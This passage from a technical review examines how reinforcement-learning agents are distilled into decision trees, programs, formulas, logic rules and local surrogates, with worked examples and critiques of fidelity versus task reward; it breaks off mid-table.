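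Individual leaves can be informative. For a car that has almost stopped on the left slope, the tree gave pushing right the highest value, −29.4, which makes sense because the push builds momentum. The whole model is much harder to understand. The cart-pole version had about 416 leaves, each with its own equation. In Flappy Bird, where the inputs are 6,400 pixels, Liu, Schulte and colleagues resorted to highlighting the most influential pixels, much like a saliency map.

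### Where to collect the states

The choice of training states matters even for the simplest trees. In *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models*, Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues (2023) investigated why their earlier method, which fitted trees to recordings of the agent, had failed on some tasks. A good agent swings a pendulum upright within moments and then holds it there, so most of the records are near-duplicates from one small region of the state space. A tree needs the records of the swing to succeed, but these are so few that they have little influence on the fit. Other regions never appear because the agent has learned to avoid them.

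They tried two remedies. The first draws random states from a box somewhat larger than the region the agent visits and records the agent's action in each. This covers the gaps, but some of the states may be impossible, and the agent's actions in those don't indicate how it behaves in real ones. For example, the agent receives the pendulum's angle as a sine and a cosine, and two numbers drawn independently will usually not be the sine and cosine of any angle.

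The second remedy, which worked best of the three, is close to DAgger. It starts with 20,000 records of the agent and in each round adds 1,000 from states visited by the best tree so far. The states that proved essential were often just off the agent's usual path, where an imperfect tree strays but a good agent does not.

With these methods, trees of modest depth solved all seven test tasks, and a tree of depth 2 could land a simulated spacecraft, a task with eight input variables. But depth can be a misleading measure of simplicity. Many of the trees in the study are oblique, meaning each test compares a weighted sum of all the inputs with a threshold. An oblique tree of depth 2 for the spacecraft has up to three tests with eight weights each, and these tests are hard to interpret at a glance. Engelhardt and colleagues also chose between candidate trees by their return, and the trees often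 outperformed the agents they came from. For the reasons Zhou gave, such trees are attractive as replacements for the agents but may not describe them accurately.

### Several agents at once

When several agents act together, the right action for one depends on what the others do. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, extend VIPER to this case in two ways. Their simpler algorithm, IVIPER, fits a tree to each agent separately while the others keep using their networks. This suits someone who wants to understand one member of a team. But if every agent then switches to its tree, each tree has to work with partners that were not present during fitting.

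MAVIPER grows all the trees together, one level at a time. Before it adds a test to one tree, it estimates what the other trees will do once they are complete, and it discards records on which too few of the trees would match their agents. It does this because one agent's correct action helps little if its partners choose the wrong ones. It also changes VIPER's weight by averaging the loss from a bad action over the actions the other agents might take, instead of assuming that they act as their networks would.

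In one test, two defenders had to cover two targets so that an adversary could not tell which was the real one. With trees of depth 4, MAVIPER's defenders succeeded 77% of the time and IVIPER's 33%, averaged over a range of opponents. This may be because each MAVIPER defender's tree mostly used the position of a different target, whereas both IVIPER defenders' trees concentrated on the real one.

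That division of labour is easy to read in the trees, but the networks may not divide the work the same way. Milani, Zhang and colleagues say they mean to deploy the trees instead of the networks, and discarding records makes sense for that purpose. But the discarded records come from situations where small trees fail to reproduce what the networks do together, so an explanation based on the trees misses those situations. IVIPER produces trees that work less well as a team but match the individual agents more closely.

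### A tree for a power grid

Studies from 2026 apply the same ideas to more realistic problems. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained an agent to prevent overloads on a simulated grid with 14 substations. The agent has 219 possible actions and works by switching equipment between busbars, the shared conductors inside a substation. The researchers recorded only stressed states, in which at least one line carried more than 85% of its limit, and fitted a tree with 100 leaves.

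The tree chose the agent's most probable action in 78.3% of test states, and one of the agent's top three in 99.9%. Both figures should be compared with those of a rule that always chooses the same action. One leaf, which always outputs the same action, covers 89.6% of the samples. If the test states were distributed the same way, the other leaves account for at most 10.4 points of the 78.3% agreement, so always choosing that leaf's action would have matched the agent's most probable action in at least 67.9% of states.

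In simulation the tree did better than the agent, keeping the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 episodes, against 37 for the agent and three for a policy of doing nothing. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the agent did worse because its training was short and it still picked its actions partly at random, while the tree always picks the same action in the same state. Running the agent with its most probable action every time would show how much of the gain comes from removing the randomness. A random forest, which combines the votes of 100 trees, matched the agent in only 63.3% of states, yet on average it survived exactly as long as the single tree.

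Dmitruka and Freivalds shuffled each input in turn and measured how much worse the decisions became. The agent depended mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, whereas the tree depended mainly on which busbar each element was connected to. This is the most important finding for anyone who wants to explain the agent, because an engineer who studied the tree would get the wrong idea of what the agent responds to. Shuffling can mislead when inputs are correlated, as they are likely to be in a power grid, but Dmitruka and Freivalds conclude that the tree represents the state of the grid differently from the agent.

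### Size and pruning

Many fitted trees are still too large to read as a whole. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* describes a 2026 project that fitted a tree to each agent in a team. At depth 15, each tree had about 1,800 tests. A reader can follow any single decision through at most 15 of them, but the paper relies on statistics for an overall picture. For example, 18% of the tests concern the distance to the nearest target.

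*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) starts with trees of up to 1,024 leaves and prunes them. The results before pruning show where a tree of that size is enough.

| Task | Agent's reward | Tree's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 488 |
| Mountain Car | −101 | −102 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| Lunar Lander | 149 | 233 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
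| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees nearly match the agents on the simple tasks but lose about half the reward on the two running robots, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Ringer and Tokic attribute this loss to the limit on leaves. VIPER's half-cheetah tree in 2018 kept 96% of its agent's reward, but it had almost five times as many leaves and copied a much weaker agent.

One of their pruning steps merges neighbouring leaves that hold the same action, which does not change the policy. The most successful of their three methods counts how often the running tree visits each node, removes the least-visited nodes in batches, and runs the pruned tree. If the reward has fallen too far, it restores the batch and tries again with half of it.

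On the continuous version of Lunar Lander, pruning the tree from 1,024 leaves to 126 lowered the reward from 237 to 164, but a tree with 32 leaves scored 206. This higher score may be partly chance, because scores varied widely between episodes, with standard deviations of around 90 to 150.

Ringer and Tokic accept or reject each cut by its effect on reward, so pruning can remove a branch that correctly describes the agent. For the drifting cart-pole agent from the previous section, they would accept cutting the branch that reproduces the drift if the tree then balanced the pole for longer. To prune a tree meant to explain the agent, one would have to check each cut against the agent's actions instead.

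Researchers still usually judge a tree by its success at the task. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* mainly tested whether its depth-7 tree could keep the pendulum balanced for 1,000 steps in 50 consecutive episodes. Agreement with the agent was a secondary check.

### Weighting by value on a wind farm

*Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2026) applies weighting to an offshore wind farm in Belgium. The farm sells its power in advance and pays or receives a price when its output differs from the plan. An agent decides from minute to minute how far to depart from the plan, without knowing the final price. In simulations with real data, the agent cut the cost of these differences by 93%.

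The final surrogate is an explainable boosting machine rather than a tree. It adds up a separate curve for each input and a heat map for each selected pair of inputs, so a person can see how much each contributes to a decision. Trees of depth 2 and 3 served as baselines. The boosting machine cut costs by 82%, the deeper tree by about 77%, and a simple price rule common in the industry by 54%.

Bruninx and colleagues fit the surrogate by weighting each squared error, with a weight that rises with the agent's profit in that period relative to the price rule's. The weights lowered the remaining cost by about 8% but left the overall fit to the agent's actions unchanged to two decimal places.

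This weighting resembles VIPER's but has a different effect. VIPER's weight is large where a wrong action would greatly reduce the agent's reward, whether or not the agent does well there. The wind farm's weight is large where the agent did better than the price rule and small where it did worse. Errors on the agent's bad decisions therefore count least when the surrogate is fitted, although an auditor would most want to see those decisions.

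Bruninx and colleagues also removed effects that an expert could not justify. For example, the full model had learned to keep pushing output in the direction in which it already differed from the plan, even when the difference came from a forecasting error. The edited model is easier to defend to a grid operator but a little less faithful to the agent. They investigated another odd effect instead of removing it. One of the surrogate's curves showed a much stronger response to prices between −150 and −200 euros per megawatt-hour than to prices on either side. They found the same pattern in the agent and traced it to the market, where a price in that range was more likely to stay negative until settlement.

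### Trees learned without an agent to copy

If the aim is a good, readable controller, it may be unnecessary to copy a network, since a tree can be learned directly. Early attempts to do this did badly. In Bastani and colleagues' cart-pole comparison, a method that kept refitting a tree during learning reached only 104 of 200 points after 200,000 episodes. Several later approaches work much better.

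CUSTARD (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021, *Iterative Bounding MDPs*) makes building a tree part of the task. It extends each state with a lower and an upper bound for every feature, which start as wide as possible. Besides taking ordinary actions, the learner can test whether a feature is above some value. Each test tightens one of the bounds and carries a small penalty. After an ordinary action, the bounds reset. The policy may use only the bounds, not the true state, so it must act the same way in all states that give the same test results. Any such policy is a decision tree with ordinary actions as its leaves. A neural network can learn the policy, and a short procedure then converts it exactly into a tree.

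Topin and colleagues compared CUSTARD with VIPER on a road with three lanes. The first lane is safe but earns 10% less, and the other two have potholes. Avoiding the potholes takes many lane changes at exact positions, more than a shallow tree can represent. VIPER's shallow trees imitated the expert's lane changes imperfectly and hit potholes. CUSTARD's trees used the safe lane wherever they lacked the tests to do better, and earned more at every depth limit. With no depth limit, the best version of CUSTARD earned 49.2 out of a possible 50, against 46.3 for VIPER. A version with a different learning algorithm earned only 45.4, so CUSTARD's advantage depends on how well the learning algorithm handles the enlarged task.

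Vos and Verwer search for the best possible tree of a given size. They write the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. One group of variables, x(s, a), measures how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later steps discounted. The program maximises the sum of x(s, a) times the reward over all states and actions. Its constraints keep the frequencies consistent with the task's transition probabilities, allow one test per node and one action per leaf, and set x(s, a) to zero unless the tree chooses a in s. A standard solver then finds progressively better trees and, given enough time, proves that the last one is optimal.

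They tested trees of depth 3 on 13 small tasks and gave VIPER an optimal policy to copy. The solver ran for at most two hours, and its tree was better than VIPER's on eight tasks, equal on three and worse on two. The table shows some of the results, on the same scale from random (0) to optimal (1).

| Task | VIPER | Solver |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
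| Exclusive or | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Blackjack | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tic-tac-toe against a random player | 0.80 | 0.43 |

The method needs every transition probability and reward in advance, whereas VIPER needs only a simulator and an agent to query. The method's running time can also grow exponentially. Tic-tac-toe, with 2,424 states, was too large for it to find a good tree in two hours.

A third approach trains trees with gradients, as networks are trained. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) replace the hard tests with gradual ones, as in the soft trees fitted to the Mario agent, train the whole tree by policy gradient, and then convert it into an ordinary tree. They report rewards up to seven times those of a tree trained on one fixed batch of data. Vos and Verwer ran the method on their 13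 tasks but left it out of their analysis because it did no better than a random policy.

Conversion is a weak point of this approach because the readable tree only approximates the trained one. The wind-farm study gives an idea of how large the loss can be, although its soft trees copied an agent. A soft tree of depth 3 accounted for 56% of the variation in the agent's actions when it averaged over all its leaves. The readable version, which uses only the most probable leaf, accounted for 27%, less than an ordinary tree of the same depth.

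Newer methods avoid the conversion. DTPO, from *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), uses ordinary regression-tree techniques to improve a tree step by step on a policy-gradient objective. SYMPOL, from *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), trains a tree with hard tests on single features from the start, so people read the same tree that was trained. According to *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), SYMPOL's policies are consistently among the best-performing interpretable policies on control tasks, and on several tasks they get significantly higher rewards than those from other tree-learning methods.

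### What imitation costs

Results on the 4 × 4 frozen lake show roughly how much of the loss in score comes from limiting the tree's size. The solver proved that no tree of depth 3 can score more than 0.96, so the size limit accounts for a loss of 0.04. VIPER's tree lost another 0.29. Some of that further loss may come from CART, the algorithm VIPER uses to fit its trees, rather than from imitation. In the exclusive-or task, VIPER failed to find a small tree that reproduces an optimal policy, although one exists. Measuring the loss from imitation alone would require comparing the solver's tree with the tree of the same size that best matches the policy being copied, found by an equally thorough search.

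On the larger lake, Vos and Verwer show how copying the optimal policy harms a small tree's performance. The optimal policy often crosses the right-hand side of the lake, and VIPER's tree used some of its eight leaves for the correct actions there. But the tree was too small to copy the whole route, so an agent following it never reached that side and fell into holes on the left. The solver used all its leaves for the parts of the lake that its own policy would reach.

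Those leaves on the right-hand side are useless to a controller but belong in an explanation, because the agent does go there and they record what it does. The solver's tree is better for crossing the lake, but its route differs from the agent's, and it was never compared with the agent's choices. The same is true of the other directly learned trees. CUSTARD's tree exactly describes the network that learned it, but that network could only behave like a tree. None of these methods can explain a network that is already running a power grid or a wind farm.

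Decision trees can show whether an agent needs a neural network. In one of Vos and Verwer's tasks, a robot crosses a three-dimensional grid. Copying the optimal policy exactly required a tree with 68 tests, but the solver found a tree with seven tests that earned just as much reward. The smaller tree is enough for someone who is free to replace the existing policy, while someone who has to explain that policy needs the 68 tests or an approximation to them.

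## Rules, formulas and programs

A fitted tree may be large because the agent's behaviour is complicated, or only because a tree is a poor way to express it. For example, a cart-pole agent might push right whenever θ + 0.5ω > 0, where θ is the pole's angle and ω its angular velocity. An ordinary tree tests one variable at a time, so it can only approximate this rule with a series of tests. Other notations can describe other kinds of behaviour more briefly. Logic with variables can cover "any vehicle in the same lane" in one rule, where a tree would have to test each vehicle separately. A program can also refer to earlier readings, or repeat a step until something changes.

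An ordinary tree learner needs only a list of features, but a richer notation allows far more candidate models, so researchers have to restrict the search in advance. For formulas, they supply a grammar that lists the permitted inputs, constants and operators and the ways to combine them. For logical rules, they supply predicates, which are true-or-false statements about a state, such as "there is a shelf directly ahead". For programs, they often supply a template with blanks.

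### A program that drives a racing car

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) fitted short programs to a network that drives a simulated racing car. The network reads 29 sensors and sets the car's acceleration and steering.

Their template, which they call a sketch, uses PID controllers. A PID controller is a standard engineering device that keeps a reading near a target. Its output is

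c₁P + c₂I + c₃D

where P is the gap between the target and the latest reading, I is the sum of these gaps over the last five readings, D is the change between the last two readings, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ are constants. A program that fits the sketch is either a single PID controller or a set of if-then-else statements that switch between several. The conditions for switching compare weighted sums of sensor readings with zero. The sketch leaves open which sensors to use, the values of the constants and the exact conditions.

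The search for a program runs as follows:

1. The network drives one lap, and the algorithm records the sensor readings and the network's actions.
2. The algorithm lists programs that fit the sketch, shorter ones first, and tunes their constants to imitate the recorded actions. It then runs the closest imitators on the track and starts from the one with the highest reward.
3. The current program drives a lap. For every reading along the way, the algorithm asks the network what it would have done, and adds the answer to the records.
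4. The algorithm tunes a set of programs with a structure similar to the current one. It picks the program with the smallest total distance between its outputs and the network's over all the records.
5. If the new program earns more reward than the last, the algorithm returns to step 3. Otherwise it stops and keeps the last one.

Step 3 serves the same purpose as in DAgger. The algorithm searches for a program that imitates the network because a small change to a program can alter its reward erratically, whereas its distance from the network is easier to minimize.

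Verma and colleagues tested the method with each part removed in turn. When they left out step 3, or searched the whole programming language without the sketch, they found no program that could finish a lap on either of two tracks within 12 hours. Without the network, they found a program for the easier track only, and its laps took twice as long.

One of the finished programs controls acceleration using only two of the 29 sensors. It targets an engine speed of 0.44 on the sensor's scale if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line, and 0.40 otherwise. Switching between controllers made little difference on the easier track, where the best program without any "if" was only 0.04 seconds slower per lap, but on the harder track it was six seconds slower.

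| | Network | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Lap time, easier track | 54.3 s | 61.6 s |
| Lap time, harder track | 109.7 s | 158.9 s |
| Reward per step, easier track | 118.4 | 115.3 |
| Reward per step, harder track | 71.2 | 54.9 |
| Spread of steering actions, easier track | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Spread of steering actions, harder track | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Unseen tracks completed | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The program's laps take 13% longer than the network's on the easier track and 45% longer on the harder one. Verma and colleagues present the program's smoother steering and its success on unseen tracks as advantages, which they are if the program is to replace the network. But both differences make the program misleading as an explanation of the network. The network steers much more sharply, although part of that difference may arise because each drove its own laps and met different situations. An engineer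 who used the program to predict how the network would do on a new track would expect the network to finish, but it crashed on all four.

The success on unseen tracks may depend little on the policy being a program. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the program coped with sharper turns because it drove more slowly. They trained new networks with a reward that gave half as much weight to speed. Only 13 of 30 networks learned to complete the easier track, but of those, 76% finished one unseen track and 69% the other. On the harder track, four of 15 networks learned to complete a lap, and all four finished both unseen tracks.

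PROPEL, a follow-up method from *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), also uses a network to guide the search. According to Rajabpour and colleagues, it trains the network so that its behaviour stays close to what the programs can express. This makes the network easier to copy, but it doesn't help explain a network that already exists.

### Formulas found by search

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that reproduces recorded outputs from their inputs. One common approach, genetic programming, starts with random formulas, scores how well each fits the records, and repeatedly alters and recombines the best ones.

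Wang, Bulitko and colleagues (2026), in *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation*, fit formulas to simulated creatures that move around a grid and eat grass. Each creature has a network with 300 weights, 11 inputs and five possible actions. The networks evolve over generations instead of learning by reinforcement, but the fitting uses only recorded inputs and actions, so it could be applied to a trained agent as well. The grammar contains the 11 inputs, the constants 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and operators such as absolute value and argmax, which returns the position of the largest number in a list. One formula in this language is

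argmax(grass left, grass above, grass right, grass below, grass here)

It makes the creature go wherever there is most grass.

A genetic search is slow because it starts afresh for each creature. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to write the formula directly. They generated random formulas of up to 30 symbols, ran them on random inputs, and trained the transformer to recover each formula from its inputs and outputs. On average, the transformer's formulas matched the creatures' actions more often than those from a genetic search, and the transformer produced them much faster.

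A short and accurate formula can still be hard to interpret. The actions are numbered from 1 (left) to 5 (staying put), and the creature takes the action whose number is closest to the formula's output. This suits argmax, which returns an index. But if a formula adds an energy level to an amount of grass and gets 1.7, that means "up" only because "up" happens to be number 2.

### Oblique rules for continuous actions

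ORCAID, a 2026 method by Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, produces if-then rules for agents whose actions are continuous numbers, such as forces. It needs a simulator and an agent to query, but no Q-function or hand-written predicates. The rules have a fixed form in which every condition compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold and every action is a linear equation.

ORCAID first runs the agent and groups the states it visits into clusters. It then draws new states from around the cluster centres and records the agent's action in each. Every cluster counts equally, so the most visited states do not dominate the fit. ORCAID then grows an oblique tree with a linear equation in each leaf. To find a test, it tries many random dividing planes and, if the best one still leaves too much error, refines it with an evolutionary search. It merges two neighbouring leaves when a single equation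 fits them about as well as two separate ones, and simplifies the conditions that remain. Finally, it runs the rules as DAgger would, adds states where they differ strongly from the agent, and fits again. This loop stops if the return falls, so the choice of rules depends on performance as well as fidelity.

One model of an agent that swings up and balances a pendulum has four rules, including this one:

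If 0.24y + 0.97v ≥ 0.60 and 0.19x + 0.41y + 0.89v ≥ 0.87, then torque = 6.07 − 4.94x − 4.66y.

Here x and y are the coordinates of the pendulum's free end and v is its angular velocity, all on a scale from 0 to 1. Because v has the largest weight in both conditions, the rule broadly covers states in which the pendulum is swinging in one particular direction, though a reader has to work this out from the numbers.

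Lopez-Miguel and colleagues compared ORCAID with ordinary trees and Cubist on nine tasks. Cubist is an older rule learner that also uses linear equations but tests one feature at a time. Each cell below gives the surrogate's return as a share of the agent's, its error on test data in thousandths, and its size, roughly the number of coefficients and conditions.

| Task | ORCAID | Cubist | Ordinary tree |
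|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 92%, 24, 59 | 95%, 21, 250 | 93%, 37, 1,625 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 103%, 12, 146 | 69%, 12, 1,595 | 5%, 42, 4,147 |
| Swimmer | 90%, 59, 62 | 101%, 36, 2,761 | 95%, 58, 2,384 |
| Hopper | 89%, 51, 720 | 86%, 46, 850 | 17%, 56, 4,238 |
| Half-cheetah | 78%, 51, 3,215 | 85%, 42, 7,500 | 47%, 72, 6,032 |

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues conclude that ORCAID represents the agents more accurately than existing methods. Their figures support this for ordinary trees, which had a larger error than ORCAID on seven of the nine tasks, but not for Cubist, which had a smaller error on seven. ORCAID's advantage over Cubist is that its models were smaller on every task. Its size advantage over ordinary trees is harder to judge, because the size given for a tree is its number of leaves times the number of features, even though each test uses only one feature. The half-cheetah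 model, with a size of 3,215, is too large for anyone to read as a whole.

Fidelity and return again diverged widely on the double pendulum. ORCAID and Cubist had the same average error, but one kept all of the agent's return and the other about two-thirds. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues attribute this to how sensitive the pendulum's balance is to small differences in force.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also used the rules to test the agents. The swimmer, a simulated jointed body, is symmetrical, so a good rule for a bend to one side should have a mirror image for a bend to the other. The researchers mirrored the conditions of an ORCAID rule and let the rule override the agent wherever the mirrored conditions held. Some of these changes raised the return, by up to 4.2%, which suggests that the agent had not fully learned the symmetry. The researchers measured the gain on the agent, so this finding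 holds even if the rule describes the agent imperfectly.

### Rules in logic

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) describes behaviour through relations between objects. Inductive logic programming searches for a short set of logical rules that, together with known facts, yields the recorded examples. In the main test, two agents in a simulated warehouse with 32 shelves fetch the requested ones and take them to a delivery point.

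The researchers wrote the predicates by hand. These state whether an agent is carrying nothing, a requested shelf or some other shelf, and give the direction and distance of any requested shelf, delivery point or other agent within three cells. Each recorded step becomes an example in which the rules, given these facts, should output only the action that the agent took. A program called ILASP looks for the shortest set of rules that does this.

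For one agent it found ten rules. In plain words, three of them are:

- Move forward if carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north.
- Turn right if carrying a requested shelf and a delivery point is at least one cell to the east.
- Move forward if carrying an unrequested shelf and the other agent is somewhere to the west.

The first two make sense as ways to fetch and deliver shelves. The third is just as easy to read, but it is not obvious why the agent would behave like that.

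Veronese and colleagues measure how well the rules fit with an "activation rate". For an action a, it is

(steps where the agent took a and the rules output a) / (steps where the agent took a)

The full set of rules matched around 8% of the agents' actions early in training and almost 30% at its peak. This measure is lenient because it does not penalize rules for predicting actions that the agent did not take. For example, a rule to always move forward would score 100% on the steps where the agent moved forward.

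The choice of predicates may explain part of the low rate. They leave out the positions of unrequested shelves, for instance, so two different situations can look identical. If the agent moved forward in one and turned left in the other, no set of rules using these predicates can be right about both. During training, the rate rose considerably for loading and unloading shelves but hardly changed for movements. Veronese and colleagues point out that movements can substitute for one another, since three left turns equal one right turn, while nothing substitutes for loading. The loading rules also held up best in larger warehouses, so they are the most trustworthy part of this surrogate.

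### Programs written by language models

Language models can write candidate programs without a hand-made sketch. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, present a method called ROTE that needs only a record of what an agent observed and did. A language model reads the record and writes many short Python programs that might have produced it. ROTE then weights each program λ by

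p(λ | record) ∝ p(λ) × Π p(aᵢ | oᵢ, λ)

The first factor, p(λ), is a prior that favours shorter programs. The product runs over the recorded steps, where oᵢ is the observation and aᵢ is the agent's action. If the program outputs aᵢ, the step contributes 1 − ε. Otherwise, it contributes ε divided by the number of other actions, so a single mismatch does not rule a program out.

With five actions and ε = 0.1, each match contributes a factor of 0.9 and each mismatch a factor of 0.025. If two programs are equally long and one makes two fewer mistakes over the same record, it is (0.9/0.025)² = 1,296 times as probable as the other. ROTE predicts the next action by running the most probable programs and combining their outputs according to their weights.

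In one example, ROTE observes a household robot. When the robot picks up a toy, programs for tidying toys in the bedroom and programs for putting them on chairs in the living room both remain plausible. Once the robot puts the toy on a chair, ROTE gives most of the weight to the programs for putting toys on chairs.

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on a grid world with coloured blocks, where ten hand-written controllers carried out routines such as patrolling or finding all the green blocks. ROTE predicted the next action and a run of later ones from the first part of each of 100 held-out recordings. They also tested it on a household robot run by a language model and on human players. ROTE was up to 50% more accurate than the alternatives, which included behaviour cloning and asking a language model directly for the next action. It predicted human players' actions about as well as other people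 did.

None of these agents was a network trained by reinforcement learning. The hand-written controllers are short programs, so they are an easy case for a method that looks for short programs. The robot and the human players are a better test, but a trained network that reacts to small differences in speed or angle may not follow a routine that a language model would generate. ROTE also fits its programs to one stretch of behaviour at a time, so a program that predicts the current routine well may be wrong about what the agent does elsewhere.

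In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a coding agent, which is a language model that writes and runs code on its own, reads the source code of a task and writes a program to solve it. If the agent has recorded data instead of access to the running task, it can compare its program's actions with the recorded ones and revise the code. The goal in that paper is to solve the task, but the same procedure would produce a surrogate if the goal were to match the actions of an existing policy.

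### Whether a program is easier to understand than a tree

Any decision tree can be written as a program that contains only "if" statements, so a language with more constructs should allow descriptions that are at least as short. Those descriptions may not be easier to understand. Verma and colleagues say interpretability is qualitative and hard to demonstrate by experiment, and they offer sample programs as evidence. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had six language models rate their rules, which scored higher than ordinary trees on most tasks, but they left a study with people for later.

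A program's length can understate its complexity because it leaves out the definitions of the program's terms. "If the pole is about to fall to the right, push right; otherwise push left" is a one-line program for cart-pole. But somebody has to define "about to fall to the right" in terms of position, angle and the two velocities, and that definition may be as complicated as the tree that the program replaced. In the extreme case, the definition could be "the agent's network outputs 'right'", which would give the program perfect fidelity without explaining anything about the policy.

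Trees can hide difficulty in the same way. VIPER's tree for Pong took the ball's position as input instead of the pixels, so it left out how to find the ball on the screen. A fair comparison would give trees and programs the same predicates and count the definitions as part of the length. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) moves toward this by translating different kinds of surrogate into a common language before comparing how readable they are.

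The meaning of the warehouse rules can depend heavily on how their terms are defined. The rule for approaching a shelf to the north has no condition on which way the agent is facing, so it makes sense only if "north" means "straight ahead". Under another rule, an agent carrying nothing should load when a requested shelf is at distance zero to both the east and the south. Veronese and colleagues say this rule applies when the agent is one cell directly below the shelf, but the conditions seem to put the shelf in the agent's own cell.

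A fixed vocabulary can also hide what the agent responds to. If the agent reacts to something that no predicate describes, the search will use whichever predicate tends to be true at the same time. The rule about the other agent being to the west could be a case of this, for example if the two agents usually work in different parts of the warehouse. To find out, one would have to move only the other agent in the simulator and see whether the first agent still moves forward.

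## Explaining one decision or one region

To explain why an agent is about to take a particular action, researchers can fit a small surrogate to the policy in that situation alone. Even if the whole policy takes thousands of tests to describe, it may follow a simple rule there, which a small surrogate can match closely. The surrogate is valid only near the states it was fitted to, and researchers have to decide what "near" means.

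### Similar states and reachable states

LIME, a widely used method from 2016, makes slightly altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a linear function to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) object in *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* that choosing states by similarity wastes a small surrogate's capacity on states the agent may never reach from its current one. They add that small changes in the sampled data can produce a very different linear function.

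Grouping states by similarity can also put together states that are far apart in time. Two squares on either side of a wall have almost the same coordinates, but an agent may need a dozen moves to get from one to the other. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu, 2022) therefore measures distance by the agent's movements. A step from state s to state s′ has length −log p, where p is the probability that the agent makes that step under its policy. Adding these lengths corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the shortest path is the most likely one. Two steps with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 have a joint probability of 0.72, so together they are shorter than a single step with probability 0.5.

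Luss and colleagues' method, SSX, groups states connected by likely paths, then picks the states through which many paths leave each group. On a grid with four rooms, the groups matched the rooms almost exactly and the selected states were the doors. VIPER's tree grouped the same squares by action, which scattered each group across the rooms. In larger games, SSX considers only states within six or eight moves of the current one. Luss and colleagues also asked 32 people whether a Pac-Man agent was eating food or hunting the ghost. The participants answered correctly more often from SSX's output than from a display of VIPER's rules.

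### A tree of likely futures

Mern and colleagues fit their surrogate only to states that the agent could reach from the current one. The result is a tree, but its nodes are actions instead of tests, and each path from the root is a sequence of actions the agent may take. The algorithm builds it as follows:

1. It makes one or two thousand copies of the current state and places them at the root, which holds the agent's action in that state.
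2. It moves every copy forward one step in a simulator. If the task involves chance, the copies end up in different states.
3. It finds the agent's preferred action in each new state and creates a node for the most common one. If a single node would misrepresent the agent too much, it adds a node for the next most common action, and so on up to a limit.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for every node that holds enough copies, until the episode ends or the tree reaches a maximum depth.

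For an agent with a Q-function, step 3 measures misrepresentation as the value lost by taking the node's action instead of the agent's. Suppose the agent would go left in 700 of 1,000 copies, right in 280 and up in 20. If going left or right instead of up loses almost no value, the tree gets two branches, with probabilities of roughly 0.7 and 0.3. Each node also shows an estimated return and examples of the states that lead to it.

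The 20 copies that would have gone up now move left or right with the rest of their node, so predictions deeper in the tree describe a slightly simplified policy. The method also needs a simulator and a new tree for each starting state.

In one test, an agent chose the order in which cities should start vaccinating during a simulated epidemic. The average states at the tree's nodes showed that the agent favoured cities with many people still susceptible over the most heavily infected ones. To score the trees, Mern and colleagues restricted the agent to the actions on the tree's branches. The average score fell from −149.8 to −152.2, a loss of 1.6%, while a LIME model lost 23.0%. This comparison is probably biased towards the trees, because the agent's network still chose among the branches and the 1.6% therefore measures only the loss from leaving out other actions.

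On a small grid, the trees lost nothing when every move succeeded and 4.4% when one move in ten went wrong. Limiting the depth to 3 instead of 10 reduced that loss to 1.3%, partly because the unrestricted agent takes over where the tree ends. These scores don't measure whether events that a tree gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time, which matters most to someone who uses the tree as a forecast.

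### Dividing the state space into cells

Another approach covers the whole policy with many local models. In *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026) place a set of centres in the state space. The states nearest to each centre form a Voronoi cell, and each cell has a linear function that computes the action from the state's features.

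The algorithm starts with a single cell and fits its linear function to 100 recorded episodes. It then uses the agent's critic, a network that estimates Q-values, to evaluate the action the function would take in each state beyond a minimum distance from the centre. It keeps the states with the lowest values (the worst 50% to 80%, depending on the task), groups them by similarity, and makes the middle of each group a new centre. Then it refits all the functions and repeats.

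Every action has a low Q-value in a hopeless state, so a low Q-value does not always mean that the linear function chose badly. The algorithm may therefore add cells where the surrogate already matches the agent. Ranking states by V(s) − Q(s, σ(s)), the loss used in VIPER's theory, would avoid this.

Deproost and colleagues compared the method with a variant that picks new centres at random. The table shows averages over 20 runs.

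| Task | Agent's return | Return with critic | Return with random centres | Cells with critic | Cells with random centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
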